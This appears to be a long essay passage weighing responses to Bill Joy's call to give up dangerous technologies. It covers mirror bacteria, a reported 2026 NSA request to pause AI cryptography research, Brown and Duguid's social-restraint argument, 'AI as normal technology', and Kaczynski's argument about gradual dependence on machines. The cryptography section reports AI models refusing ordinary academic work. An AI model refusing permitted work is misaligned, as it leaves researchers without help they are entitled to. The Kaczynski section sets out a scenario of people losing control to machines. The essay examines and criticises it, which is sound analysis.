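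Asilomar was also a much easier case than the one Joy had in mind. The experts were a small community, most of them depended on public money, and they gave up some experiments for months rather than permanently. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. Dyson argued more broadly that regulating technology is a human problem that requires trust between people who disagree, and he feared that Joy's article would create distrust.

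### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, applied relinquishment to an organism that does not exist. They warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium. Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things on Earth build their proteins and DNA almost entirely from one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. The scientists feared that immune systems might fail to recognise it, and that it might spread through people, animals and plants with few natural enemies, as a biological version of gray goo.

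The scientists thought the work would take at least ten years. They asked researchers not to pursue it, and funders not to pay for it, unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been trying to make a mirror cell and gave up the project. The scientists wanted work on individual mirror molecules to continue, because these last longer in the body than ordinary ones and may make good drugs. Their proposal is a clear case of fine-grained relinquishment, and it contradicts Stock's claim that people would not agree to give up a technology until a disaster had happened.

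In 2025 the discussion turned to how far research on mirror life should be allowed to go. Scientists debated this in February at Asilomar, at a meeting marking the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference there, and again at conferences in Paris and Manchester. Some wanted research to stop before anyone made the larger parts that a living mirror cell would need. Ting Zhu, a biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, disagreed in *Nature* that September. He thought a mirror organism was a long way off and warned against restrictions that would hold back useful research on mirror-image molecules.

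This dispute repeats, on a smaller scale, the earlier objection that useful and dangerous research are entangled. Almost everyone involved agrees that the finished bacterium should not be made, but the same intermediate steps might lead to either a drug or the organism. Setting the limit close to the finished cell restricts less research but leaves less time to react if someone decides to cross it.

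In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds before midnight, compared with the nine minutes Joy had quoted. The Bulletin included mirror life among its concerns and said the international community still had no plan for dealing with the risk. No laboratory is known to have made a mirror bacterium, but nobody is able to make one, so the restraint has not yet been seriously tested.

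### Why some restraints lasted

The United States kept to its renunciation of biological weapons, and the Asilomar rules lasted until officials relaxed them. In both cases the people who held back lost little. The American military had other weapons, and the biologists soon resumed most of their experiments. Soviet leaders thought they had more to gain from secret weapons, and many Soviet officials believed the Americans were cheating too. Neither side could reassure the other because there were no inspectors.

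Inspection helps, but it does not remove the motive to cheat. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which Joy also praised, has inspectors, and by July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Syria joined in 2013 but used chemical weapons again afterwards, as the inspectors concluded. They could investigate the attacks and name the government responsible, but they could not destroy weapons that a government had hidden.

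A narrow ban is easier to keep when people can recognise a violation. The Biological Weapons Convention permits medical work on dangerous germs, and Biopreparat used this permission to disguise its weapons work. A mirror bacterium would be easier to identify, since no ordinary medical laboratory needs one. Joy's broader proposal had few of these advantages. Rival companies and governments would have had to abandon profitable work that looked much like the work they could keep, and to trust that everyone else was doing the same.

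### The request to pause cryptography research

In December 2026 the argument over relinquishment moved to cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. AI models had become good at finding its weaknesses. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two attacks that the company's researchers found with an unreleased model. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and the other worked against a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026) the next day, thought the timing could hardly be better. The world was already replacing its old codes with "post-quantum" ones, designed to withstand quantum computers, and he thought it was better to find bad candidates before people relied on them.

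Later discoveries alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that makes and breaks codes. On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) said the agency had made the request weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the companies had not broken modern encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. It was unclear whether every company had paused.

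In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had promptly told the government (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American government's post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years early, but announced no pause in research.

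Accounts of the government's role differed. *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) cited a Reuters report that the NSA was still considering restrictions. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) described a directive to three companies, including Google, and noted that its legal basis was unclear. On 8 December the agency disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

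Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, opposed slowing discovery in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), though she welcomed caution about when and how to disclose a discovery. People trust a code because many experts have tried to break it and failed. She also argued that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would not stop an adversary from making them. The companies quoted her argument in their statement. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but her reasoning is standard among cryptographers. Castro likewise warned in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (2026) that limits on looking for flaws could leave Americans more exposed.

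Her argument is strong for cryptography because the flaws exist whether or not anyone looks for them. If American researchers stop looking, a foreign team can still find the same flaws. The argument does not apply to mirror bacteria, which can infect people only if someone makes them, so restraint removes the danger.

There is still a reason to delay publishing an attack. A stolen method will do much less harm once banks and governments have changed their codes, although it could still expose old messages that someone has recorded. The secrecy also has a natural end, as the moratorium before Asilomar did. Because only a few companies have models this capable, the American government can speak to all of them. It has no such influence over laboratories in China and cannot inspect them.

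A pause in which the NSA supervised the remaining work would also fail Vinge's test, because the agency would keep a code-breaking ability that it had asked others to give up. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Grubbs (2026), a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, feared that the agency could gain the control over independent research that it had sought at various times for half a century. He reported that AI models were refusing to assist colleagues with ordinary academic work that the models would have helped with weeks before, and that Anthropic had just announced sweeping new limits. Academics help test post-quantum codes. If they lose access to the best tools for finding flaws, the world will be hurrying to adopt codes that fewer independent experts have been able to attack.

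## Brown and Duguid's reply that society restrains technology

Joy had asked scientists to restrain dangerous technology. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied that society restrains it in other ways too, and that Joy had missed this because he looked only at the technology. Brown was chief scientist of Xerox and directed its Palo Alto Research Center, where Drexler and Merkle had simulated molecular machines on computers. Duguid was a researcher in social and cultural studies at Berkeley. Their reply first appeared on 13 April 2000 in The Industry Standard, a magazine about the internet business. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) expanded it into the fullest answer Joy received at the time.

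Brown and Duguid agreed that Joy's dangers deserved attention, but they argued that forecasters, whether hopeful or gloomy, suffer from "tunnel vision". Forecasters work out what a machine could do and leave out the governments, courts, companies, neighbours and customers who will help decide what becomes of it.

### A nuclear reactor in every home

In July 1940 R. M. Langer, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, told readers of Collier's magazine that uranium-235 would heat and light their homes. He predicted that a reactor the size of a typewriter would power the family car, but that people would prefer a family rocket for most journeys. He expected cheap energy to do away with class, cities and nations. He admitted that nobody had worked any of this out yet, but he considered the remaining problems "difficulties of detail".

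Brown and Duguid called this habit counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million". A forecaster sees someone take the first step and assumes the rest will follow. They thought Joy did this when he went from self-copying chains of amino acids to a robot species. Stuart Kauffman, whose article on these chains Joy had cited, was himself unsure whether the discovery was "a mere curiosity or seminal".

Society did little to stop Langer's household reactor because physical limits were enough to prevent it. A chain reaction gives off radiation that only heavy shielding can block, and such shielding is practical in a submarine but not in a car. Oppenheimer wrote in 1945, long before any public protest, that he did not expect nuclear cars or aircraft.

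Large power stations are a fairer test. In 1974 experts predicted that the United States would have some 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100. Brown and Duguid attribute the shortfall to environmentalists, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties. But money mattered at least as much. Electricity companies were already cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, several years before the accident at Three Mile Island, because demand had slowed and costs had risen. Safety rules were one cause of the rising costs, so the social and economic explanations overlap.

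The counting argument also doesn't help us decide which forecasts to believe. Brown and Duguid conceded that hardly anyone predicts explosive growth before it happens, as with the web after the Mosaic browser appeared in 1993. Someone who doubted every bold forecast would have correctly dismissed nuclear rockets but would also have missed the growth of the web.

### The reversal over genetically modified crops

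In the late 1990s the companies that sold genetically modified seeds seemed unstoppable. Soon European groups had put legal and political obstacles in their way, protesters in India had attacked seed sellers, and Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds. Then StarLink, a modified maize that American regulators had approved only for animals, turned up in human food. Aventis, the company behind it, had earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink and faced costs of hundreds of millions. In January 2001 a disappointed supporter told the New York Times that food biotechnology was "dead".

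The genetically modified crop industry recovered, and the area planted grew from about 44 million hectares in 2000 to more than 200 million in 2024. Over 90 percent of American maize, soybeans and cotton is now modified. The European Union still grows very little, but it imports modified soy to feed its animals. Sterile seeds, which farmers could not have saved and replanted, never reached the market. The opposition had a lasting effect on where the crops grew and which products companies sold, but Brown and Duguid, writing at its height, overestimated how badly it had set the industry back.

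Such partial restraint would do little against some of the dangers Joy described. A country that refuses modified maize is mostly unaffected if its neighbours grow it, but a contagious organism that escapes in one country can reach all the others. Public opposition also does not reliably target the dangerous products. In 2000, scientists announced Golden Rice, engineered to supply vitamin A to malnourished children. The Philippines approved it for commercial growing only in 2021, and a court there stopped it in 2024.

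### What a replicator needs from its surroundings

Brown and Duguid answered Joy's central fear by pointing out that nothing copies itself without help from its surroundings. Merkle had written that artificial replicators work only in carefully controlled conditions, and that even those are difficult to design. Brown and Duguid concluded that the first such machines would be weak and depend on special environments, so people could control the machines by controlling those environments. Recent self-copying DNA structures fit this description.

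Living things are hardier, and Brown and Duguid gave the example of *Caulerpa taxifolia*, a seaweed that had spread out of control. It had escaped from aquariums and was spreading off France and California, where it had few natural enemies. In the Mediterranean, biologists found a patch of about one square metre below Monaco's aquarium in 1984. Nobody removed it, and by 2000 the seaweed affected some 130 square kilometres of seabed. In California, divers found it in a lagoon in June 2000, and workers covered the plants with tarpaulins and put chlorine underneath. Officials declared the seaweed eradicated in 2006, after an effort that cost about $7 million. People could alter the environment to stop a replicator, but they had to find it early and in a confined place.

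Brown and Duguid also argued that a virus must not be "too efficient", because it will die out if it kills its hosts too quickly. This is true of a virus that has only one host species and kills before it can spread. This limit gives less protection against a disease that spreads before its victims fall ill or survives in another species. For example, the chytrid fungus, which lives on some frogs without killing them, has probably driven about 90 other amphibian species to extinction.

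Brown and Duguid thought humanity's great advantage over frogs was its ability to organise a response. They listed hand washing, burial rules and the reporting of infectious diseases as ways people had made their surroundings less hospitable to germs. The COVID-19 pandemic partly supports their view. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020 and regulators approved the first vaccines that December, but the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021.

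Governments and companies could in principle limit the spread of AI models in the same way, by controlling the processors the models run on. But people cleared the Californian lagoon of seaweed they did not want, whereas they want AI and are building data centres for it as fast as they can.

### Malthus and the warning that prevents a disaster

Brown and Duguid used Thomas Malthus's argument about population as their main historical example of a mistaken fear of self-replication. Malthus argued that an unchecked population would double every 25 years, while food production could at best grow by its original amount in the same time. Over 200 years, population would multiply by 256 and food production by nine. By 2000 the world's population had grown about sixfold, and harvests had kept pace.

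Malthus meant the 256 to show what could not happen, though Brown and Duguid treated it as a forecast. He expected hunger, disease and late marriage to hold population down to what the food supply allowed, which is close to Brown and Duguid's own point about replicators and their surroundings. But he wrongly assumed that people who could feed more children would have them. The sixfold growth in population is well within the ninefold growth he allowed for food, and as Brown and Duguid observe, richer countries now tend to have smaller families than poorer ones. City life changed how many children people wanted, which Malthus's arithmetic could not have predicted, so on this point the example strongly supports Brown and Duguid's argument.

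Brown and Duguid also credited Malthus and the novelist H. G. Wells with helping to prevent the futures the two writers feared, because their warnings stirred people to act. They gave no evidence that Malthus had this effect. In the longer version, they attributed the escape from the future he feared to better farming and smaller families, and the response they traced to him was the harsh treatment of the poor under the nineteenth-century Poor Laws. Brown and Duguid feared that exaggerating the dangers Joy described might similarly make people willing to give up civil liberties.

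The ozone layer is a better example of a warning that worked. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. In 1987 governments agreed to limit these gases. Scientists have since measured falling amounts of them and a slow recovery of the ozone.

Without measurements like these, it is hard to know why a disaster did not happen. Brown and Duguid cited the year 2000 problem as one that society had prevented. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it, but countries that spent little also had few failures. Joy's essay also deserves little credit for the absence of gray goo, since nobody has known how to make it.

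### Robots that could not learn

Brown and Duguid were most dismissive about robots. They wrote that real robots could not learn "in any significant way" and were still far from being as chatty as C-3PO in *Star Wars*. They thought computer science was almost as far as ever from building a machine with the common sense, language or social skills of a five-year-old.

They supported this with a poll from Humanoids 2000, a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that September. Experts there rated the possibility that robots "will eventually displace human beings" on a scale from zero to five, and their collective answer was zero. Brown and Duguid took the result from a New York Times article by Kenneth Chang, and they do not say how many experts took part. The question had no time limit, so an answer of zero ruled out displacement even in the distant future. Rodney Brooks, who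 directed the institute's AI laboratory, was more modest in his opening talk. He said that people had only vague ideas of how they would use robots and were "probably completely wrong" about how robots would be used 20 years later, according to MIT News' *Experts on humanoid robots discuss their creations' future* (2000).

Expert opinion has moved since then. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to lead to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. These were different experts answering a different question, but few of them would have put the risk at zero.

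The technical claims have failed. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, given only the rules of chess, learned by playing against itself and within hours was better than any human. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people hold two typed conversations at once, one with a person and one with GPT-4.5, which they had told to play a character. The judges picked the program as the human 73 percent of the time. Brown and Duguid were more accurate about robots' physical abilities, and their remark that robots were a long way from making good dance partners would still be fair in 2026. They also gave no date, saying only that such abilities would be lacking "for a long time". But they had seen decades of slow progress in machine learning and assumed that it would stay slow. Joy's assumption that it would speed up proved more accurate.

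They also listed things machines would have to do before they could threaten society, including entering a debate, engineering a cartel and passing a law. Programs have since come closer to all three. IBM's Project Debater argued against a champion debater in 2019. In simulations by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, pricing programs learned, without communicating, to keep prices high and to punish rivals that cut them. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil passed a law about water meters, and the councillor who had proposed it then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. Brown and Duguid had imagined that machines would need a social life of their own before they mattered to society, but ChatGPT's text became law because a human councillor proposed it and the council voted for it.

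### AI as normal technology

The social argument can hold even if machines are intelligent. Nuclear reactors worked, but regulators still slowed their spread. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a version of this argument for capable AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet. Such technologies can transform the world, but they do so through people and organisations, usually over decades.

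Narayanan and Kapoor separate inventing an AI method from making products, deciding to use them, and carrying out the wider changes that make them useful. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings, retrain workers and reorganise production. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

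Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists is a modern example of counting from one to a million. Hinton, an AI pioneer, said that people should stop training radiologists because programs would do better within five years. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan contrasts this with projections that the profession will grow for decades, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

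Brown and Duguid doubted both technical and social forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, think the technical ones are now easier. Their example is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay on what 2026 would look like, which was "eerily accurate" about AI itself but mostly wrong about its effects on society. They conclude that governments should prepare to adapt to effects nobody foresaw.

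By November 2026 the emphasis of this position had changed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. For instance, they accept that clinical trials will delay cures that AI helps to discover, but they want to know how to make the trials faster. Like Brown and Duguid, who had called for "radically new institutions", they think existing institutions need serious reform.

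The evidence on jobs has so far supported their view. The journalist Derek Thompson raised the question again in May in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He accepted their view of the labour market, since American unemployment was still below 5 percent, but thought the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons might justify extraordinary government controls.

In their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption", so slow adoption does not protect against misuse. They also agreed with Joy that inspectors would have no scarce material to guard, but they drew the opposite conclusion from this. They argued that if a ban can delay dangerous abilities by only a few months,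 governments should put the effort into resilience instead, by finding software flaws in hospitals and power grids and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They admitted that this requires coordination among many public bodies, which the American government does badly.

### When the institutions use AI too

The sharpest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is over who sets the speed of adoption. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, which expects very rapid progress, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users when the most aggressive ones will matter more. A hospital needs long meetings, a contract and staff training to adopt a program that predicts sepsis, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The group cites surveys in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and 51 percent of government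 employees used AI at least several times a week.

The figure for doctors looks high, since a survey of about 1,000 British general practitioners in early 2024 found that 20 percent used such tools in their work. But ChatGPT was then little more than a year old, and reaching 20 percent in that time is fast for a profession as regulated as medicine. The group thinks adoption will matter most in AI companies, in armed forces, and in governments, which are also supposed to restrain everyone else.

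Nuclear power shows how relying on a technology can weaken society's restraint of it. In 1978 Austrians voted narrowly against opening their first nuclear power station, which was already complete. They had never used its electricity, so they had little to give up. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors. In 2015 its parliament set a target of reducing that share to 50% by 2025, later postponed the date to 2035, and abandoned the target in 2023. Concern about the climate and gas supplies influenced the decision, but so did the difficulty of replacing that much electricity.

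An institution that relies on a technology can still restrain part of it if it has a substitute for that part. Regulators could ground the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 because airlines had other aircraft. A ministry that finds a fault in one company's AI model can switch to another company's. If the problem is in all the models, or in using AI for the task at all, the only substitute is staff who can still do the work. Brown and Duguid recommended disconnecting from the network as a last resort against computer viruses, but a company like Maersk can no longer stay disconnected for long. Some researchers now argue that institutions could eventually stop needing people, though Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject the idea of a "truly post-human bureaucracy" in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026).

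Brown and Duguid valued institutions partly for being slow, since delay gives people time to think. This helps while an institution is deciding whether to adopt a technology, but once its employees have adopted the technology on their own, slowness delays the rules for using it.

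## The Unabomber manifesto's argument about dependence on machines

In his 1995 manifesto, Kaczynski argued that a society could drift into dependence on machines until it could no longer switch them off, much as an institution can come to rely on AI before anyone in charge has decided that it should. By the time he published it, his bombs had killed Hugh Scrutton, Thomas Mosser and Gilbert Murray and injured more than 20 others. The murders are not evidence for or against his reasoning, much of which other writers had set out before him.

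### How people could lose control without giving it up

In paragraphs 171 to 179 of the manifesto, Kaczynski considers what life would be like if industrial society survived the next few decades and ran smoothly. He first supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people, so that nobody needs to work. The machines then either make all their own decisions or remain under the control of some people.

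If the machines decide, Kaczynski declines to guess how they would behave. He says only that humanity would be at their mercy. He expects readers to object that people would never be foolish enough to hand over all their power, and he answers that they could lose it without ever choosing to. His reasoning has five steps:

1. Society's problems become more complex, and machines become more intelligent.
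2. People let machines make more and more decisions, because the machines' decisions bring better results.
3. Eventually the decisions that keep society running are too complex for people to make intelligently.
4. People depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".
5. The machines are therefore in effective control, although nobody surrendered power and no machine seized it.

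The argument requires only that people keep making choices that seem sensible at the time. It does not depend on a malfunction, a villain or a machine that seeks power. Earlier in the manifesto, Kaczynski compares this to a dispute between two neighbours. The stronger one demands some of the other's land, settles for half of what he asked, and comes back later with a new demand. Each compromise looks tolerable compared with what the weaker man had the day before, but he eventually loses all his land.

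Kaczynski wrote that people "might easily" drift into dependence on machines and that the final stage "may be reached", but he did not estimate how likely this was.

### A worked illustration

An example with invented numbers shows how the steps fit together. Suppose human skill at some task, such as running a country's electricity grid, is 100. Machine skill starts at 80 and grows by 10 percent a year. In year 3 the machine reaches 106 and people hand the task over. They stop practising, and their skill then falls by 5 percent a year. From year 3 on, the machine's skill in year *n* is 80 × 1.1ⁿ and people's is 100 × 0.95ⁿ⁻³.

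| Year | Machine skill | Human skill | Performance lost by switching off | Loss if people had kept their skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 106 | 100 | 6% | 6% |
| 5 | 129 | 90 | 30% | 22% |
| 10 | 207 | 70 | 66% | 52% |
| 20 | 538 | 42 | 92% | 81% |

By year 10, switching off the machine would reduce performance by two thirds. Performance would still fall by about half if people had kept their skill, so most of the loss comes from the machine's improvement.

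But people who had stayed in practice would only return to 100, a level they had lived with before, while people who had stopped practising would fall to 70. Whether that drop would be ruinous depends on how much performance society needs. If 90 is enough to keep hospitals and water pumps running, people who had stopped practising could safely switch off the machine until year 5, but by year 6 their skill would be down to 86. And if industry had grown so much with the machine's help that society now needed 120, even people in full practice could not switch it off.

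Kaczynski's comparison with suicide therefore requires both that the machine be superior and that people either lose their old skills or come to need more. Regular practice protects against the loss of skill but not against growing needs. The rate of 5 percent is arbitrary too, and researchers have only recently begun to measure how quickly professionals such as doctors lose skills when they use AI.

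### Taking decisions back

Kaczynski thought that technical progress "can never be reversed" within a given society. Once people depend on an invention, he argued, they cannot do without it unless something more advanced replaces it. His main example was the car, which at first took nothing away from people who preferred to walk. But as more people took up driving to travel faster, governments introduced licences, insurance and traffic lights. Cities also spread out until most people lived too far from work and shops to go on foot, so driving became a necessity.

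Joy did not reprint this passage, but one of his readers used the same example. In the July 2000 letters in Wired, the producer Amy Larkin quoted the line about people never being foolish enough to hand over all their power and replied that they had already surrendered their "air, land, water, and cultural heritage" to the automobile.

The word "never" is too strong. In the 1950s and 1960s, Dutch cities made room for cars and cycling declined steeply. After protests about road deaths and the oil crisis of 1973, the cities began building cycle paths and restricting traffic, and people in the Netherlands now make more than a quarter of their trips by bicycle. The reversal was only partial, since they still own millions of cars, but it made the car optional again for many journeys. It was possible partly because the old alternative had survived. Dutch towns were still compact, and most people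 still knew how to ride a bicycle.

Competition makes dependence on machines harder to reverse. Kaczynski observed that small businesses often have to adopt a new technology to keep up with their rivals. A company that pays its staff to practise a task that a machine does better has higher costs than one that doesn't. A rule that applies to everyone removes this disadvantage. Airline pilots, for example, must regularly show in a simulator that they can cope when equipment fails, so no airline can save money by letting those skills lapse.

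### What counts as a better decision

Kaczynski says that people will delegate decisions to machines because machines bring "better results", but he does not say better by what measure. If a city lets a program assign children to schools, the average journey may get shorter, and officials who look only at travel times will call this an improvement. But the program may also separate friends and leave parents with nobody to appeal to.

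The ambiguity of "better" is a problem for his argument. If the word covers everything people value, including having a say, they will stop delegating when the loss of control outweighs the gains. If it covers only what is easy to measure, delegation will make people worse off in ways they may notice and resist.

Kaczynski could reply that whoever delegates a decision gets the benefit, while everyone shares the loss of control. Suppose each of 1,000 people gains 10 units of benefit by delegating a decision, and each delegation reduces everyone's influence by an amount worth 0.02 units per person. Anyone who delegates gains 10 units and loses only 0.02 from their own choice. But if all 1,000 delegate, each person gains 10 and loses 20. People could notice the harm and still have no reason to stop on their own.

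Factories that pollute a river are in a similar position, and governments often respond by limiting how much all of them can pollute. But Kaczynski thought that no law or custom could permanently protect people against technology. The agreement to protect the ozone layer has lasted since 1987, though manufacturers had substitutes for the gases they gave up. There may be no comparable substitute for a machine that makes better decisions than people do.

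Joy notes that Danny Hillis was responding to Kurzweil's prediction that people would merge with robots, not directly to Kaczynski, when he offered the reassurance that people would get used to gradual change. His answer settles little about delegating decisions to machines, because people can get used to things whether or not they are good for them, as they do with hearing aids and traffic noise. If people understood the alternatives and still preferred the machines' decisions, it would be harder to say what they had lost. Kaczynski would say they had lost their freedom, which he valued even for people who did not miss it.

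### Whether dependence means control

Kilty (2000), in *Bill Joy's Fears*, answered Joy premise by premise and thought it was too late to worry about dependence. He wrote that the Earth could not support its population without technology, and that he could not even publish his complaint without Microsoft's software and a format that web browsers could read. He did not find this much of a burden. People had depended on crops and animals for thousands of years without worrying about it.

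Kilty's example shows that people can depend on something without being controlled by it. People would starve without wheat, but wheat makes no decisions. A patient may need a pacemaker to stay alive, yet a doctor chooses its settings. People lose control of a machine they depend on when they can no longer set its goals, judge its results or replace it.

Kaczynski's argument is about decisions that are too complex for people to make, but judging a decision can be much easier than making it. Passengers who could not fly an aircraft can tell whether it has landed in the right city, and voters who could not set interest rates notice when prices rise. This check works well when results appear quickly and people can see them for themselves, but badly for a nuclear waste store that might leak in 200 years, or when the only information about a machine's performance comes from the machine.

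People could lose control without machines gaining it. Officials might keep a program running for years because they were afraid to change it, even though the program had no aims of its own. Nobody would then be in control, just as nobody controls a traffic jam. This would still be a serious loss.

Michael Lyons, a corporate lawyer, wrote to Wired that the growing power of computers was not an unstoppable force of nature. If everyone died, he argued, the "evolution" of computers would stop, so it was still within human control. He was right that computers depended on people, but people may have a power collectively that none of them has alone. For example, no single driver can prevent a traffic jam by staying at home, though all the drivers together could.

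The historian George Dyson objected to the title of Joy's essay. "We are not being replaced by machines; we are being incorporated into a machine," he wrote, and he thought this machine might be too intelligent for people to understand. He believed that many of the things "the Kaczynskis" feared had already happened, but he expected the future to need people "more than ever". If he was right, people could still disrupt the system they belonged to by refusing to work, even if they did not understand it.

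### A small elite in control

That source of power disappears in Kaczynski's other scenario, in which people keep control of the machines. The average person would control only a few private machines, such as a car or a personal computer, while a "tiny elite" controlled the large systems. Kaczynski thought this was already the case in 1995, but he expected the elite to gain better techniques for controlling everyone else and to stop needing their work. Most people would then be "superfluous, a useless burden on the system".

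He then considered what the elite might do with them. A ruthless elite might kill them. A more humane one might use propaganda or biological methods to lower the birth rate until they died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" might take care of everyone, make sure each person had a wholesome hobby, and give "treatment" to anyone dissatisfied. People might be happy under such care, he wrote, but they would have the status of domestic animals.

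The last of these outcomes is bad only if people need more than comfort. Kaczynski thought they did. He argued that people need to have goals, work toward them and reach at least some of them, which he called the power process. Many people would agree that a life with nothing worth doing is a poor one. But he gave little reason to think that only necessary work can give people a purpose, and many retired people find one in gardening, grandchildren or choirs.

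One can object to the harsher outcomes without holding any theory of purpose. They depend on the idea that ordinary people are safe partly because the powerful need them, which has some historical support. Many countries extended the vote during or soon after the two world wars, when governments had relied on millions of soldiers and factory workers. If machines could do the fighting and the work, strikes and mutinies would no longer threaten those in power.

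Kilty doubted that ordinary people would become superfluous, because the American economy of 2000 seemed to need "every warm body". He joked that the premise might have come from "some guy living in a Montana cabin". He was right about the labour market at the time, but Kaczynski was describing a future in which machines did everything. Kilty's better reply was that politicians would insist on belonging to any elite, and since they get their power from voters, someone would always promise to fight for the masses.

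But an election removes a government only if officials, police officers and soldiers obey the winner. An elite whose machines did those jobs could ignore the result, because it would not depend on people who might refuse to help. Kilty's argument is reassuring as long as people hold those jobs.

Kaczynski did not show that control of the machines must belong to a few. Oil is a rough comparison, because it can bring in enormous sums with few workers. In some countries the ruling family or a dictator has taken most of the money, but Norway put much of its oil money into a public fund that parliament oversees. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found the oil in 1969, so its example suggests countries should settle who controls such wealth before it arrives.

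David Morton, a historian of engineering, complained to Wired that Joy quoted fears about the elite while "apparently blind to the fact that he himself is one of those elite". People who design large systems have some influence over who will control them, and Morton wanted engineers to learn to refuse work that did not improve ordinary people's lives.

The two scenarios can also merge. An elite that owned the machines would have the same reasons as everyone else to let the machines make decisions, and might eventually be unable to switch them off. Kaczynski made a similar point when he wrote that even the few people with real power would have little freedom, because politicians and executives keep their positions only by staying within narrow limits.

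### If intelligent machines never arrive

Joy's essay quotes only the part of the argument that assumes AI succeeds. In paragraph 175, Kaczynski supposes that it fails and that human work remains necessary. Machines would still take over the simpler tasks, leaving a growing surplus of people who could not acquire the training for the rest. Those with jobs would have to be ever more skilled and obedient, and their tasks would become so specialised that the workers would be like "cells of a giant organism". People would depend more on large organisations even though no machine was making decisions for them. This idea resembles Dyson's picture of people as parts of a machine.

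Kaczynski then described a mixed outcome, in which machines do the important work and people are kept busy shining each other's shoes, driving taxis and making handicrafts. He called this "thoroughly contemptible" and predicted that many people would turn to drugs, crime, cults and hate groups. About four in five American workers already have service jobs, and nurses, cooks and teachers would reject his description of their work. His predictions have a mixed record since 1995. The US violent crime rate has fallen by roughly half from its peak in the early 1990s, but deaths from drug overdoses rose from fewer than 20,000 a year in the late 1990s to more than 100,000 in the early 2020s. Careless prescribing and the spread of fentanyl explain much of that increase.

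Kaczynski's argument also covers a future without AI, which makes it broader but harder to test, because he found something intolerable in every future he considered. He wrote that he could "envision no plausible scenarios that are any more palatable", which may only show the limits of his imagination. He made one forecast with a date, calling it "overwhelmingly probable" that people would be more dependent than ever on large organisations if the system lasted another 40 to 100 years. That period runs from 2035 to 2095, so it has not yet begun.

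### Why destroying industrial society does not follow

In paragraph 179, Kaczynski concludes that it would be better to "dump the whole stinking system and take the consequences". A reader could accept everything he says about dependence and still reject this conclusion. To justify it, he would have to show that industrial collapse would do less harm than dependence on machines, and that no milder remedy could work. In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen (2019) argues that Kaczynski shows neither.

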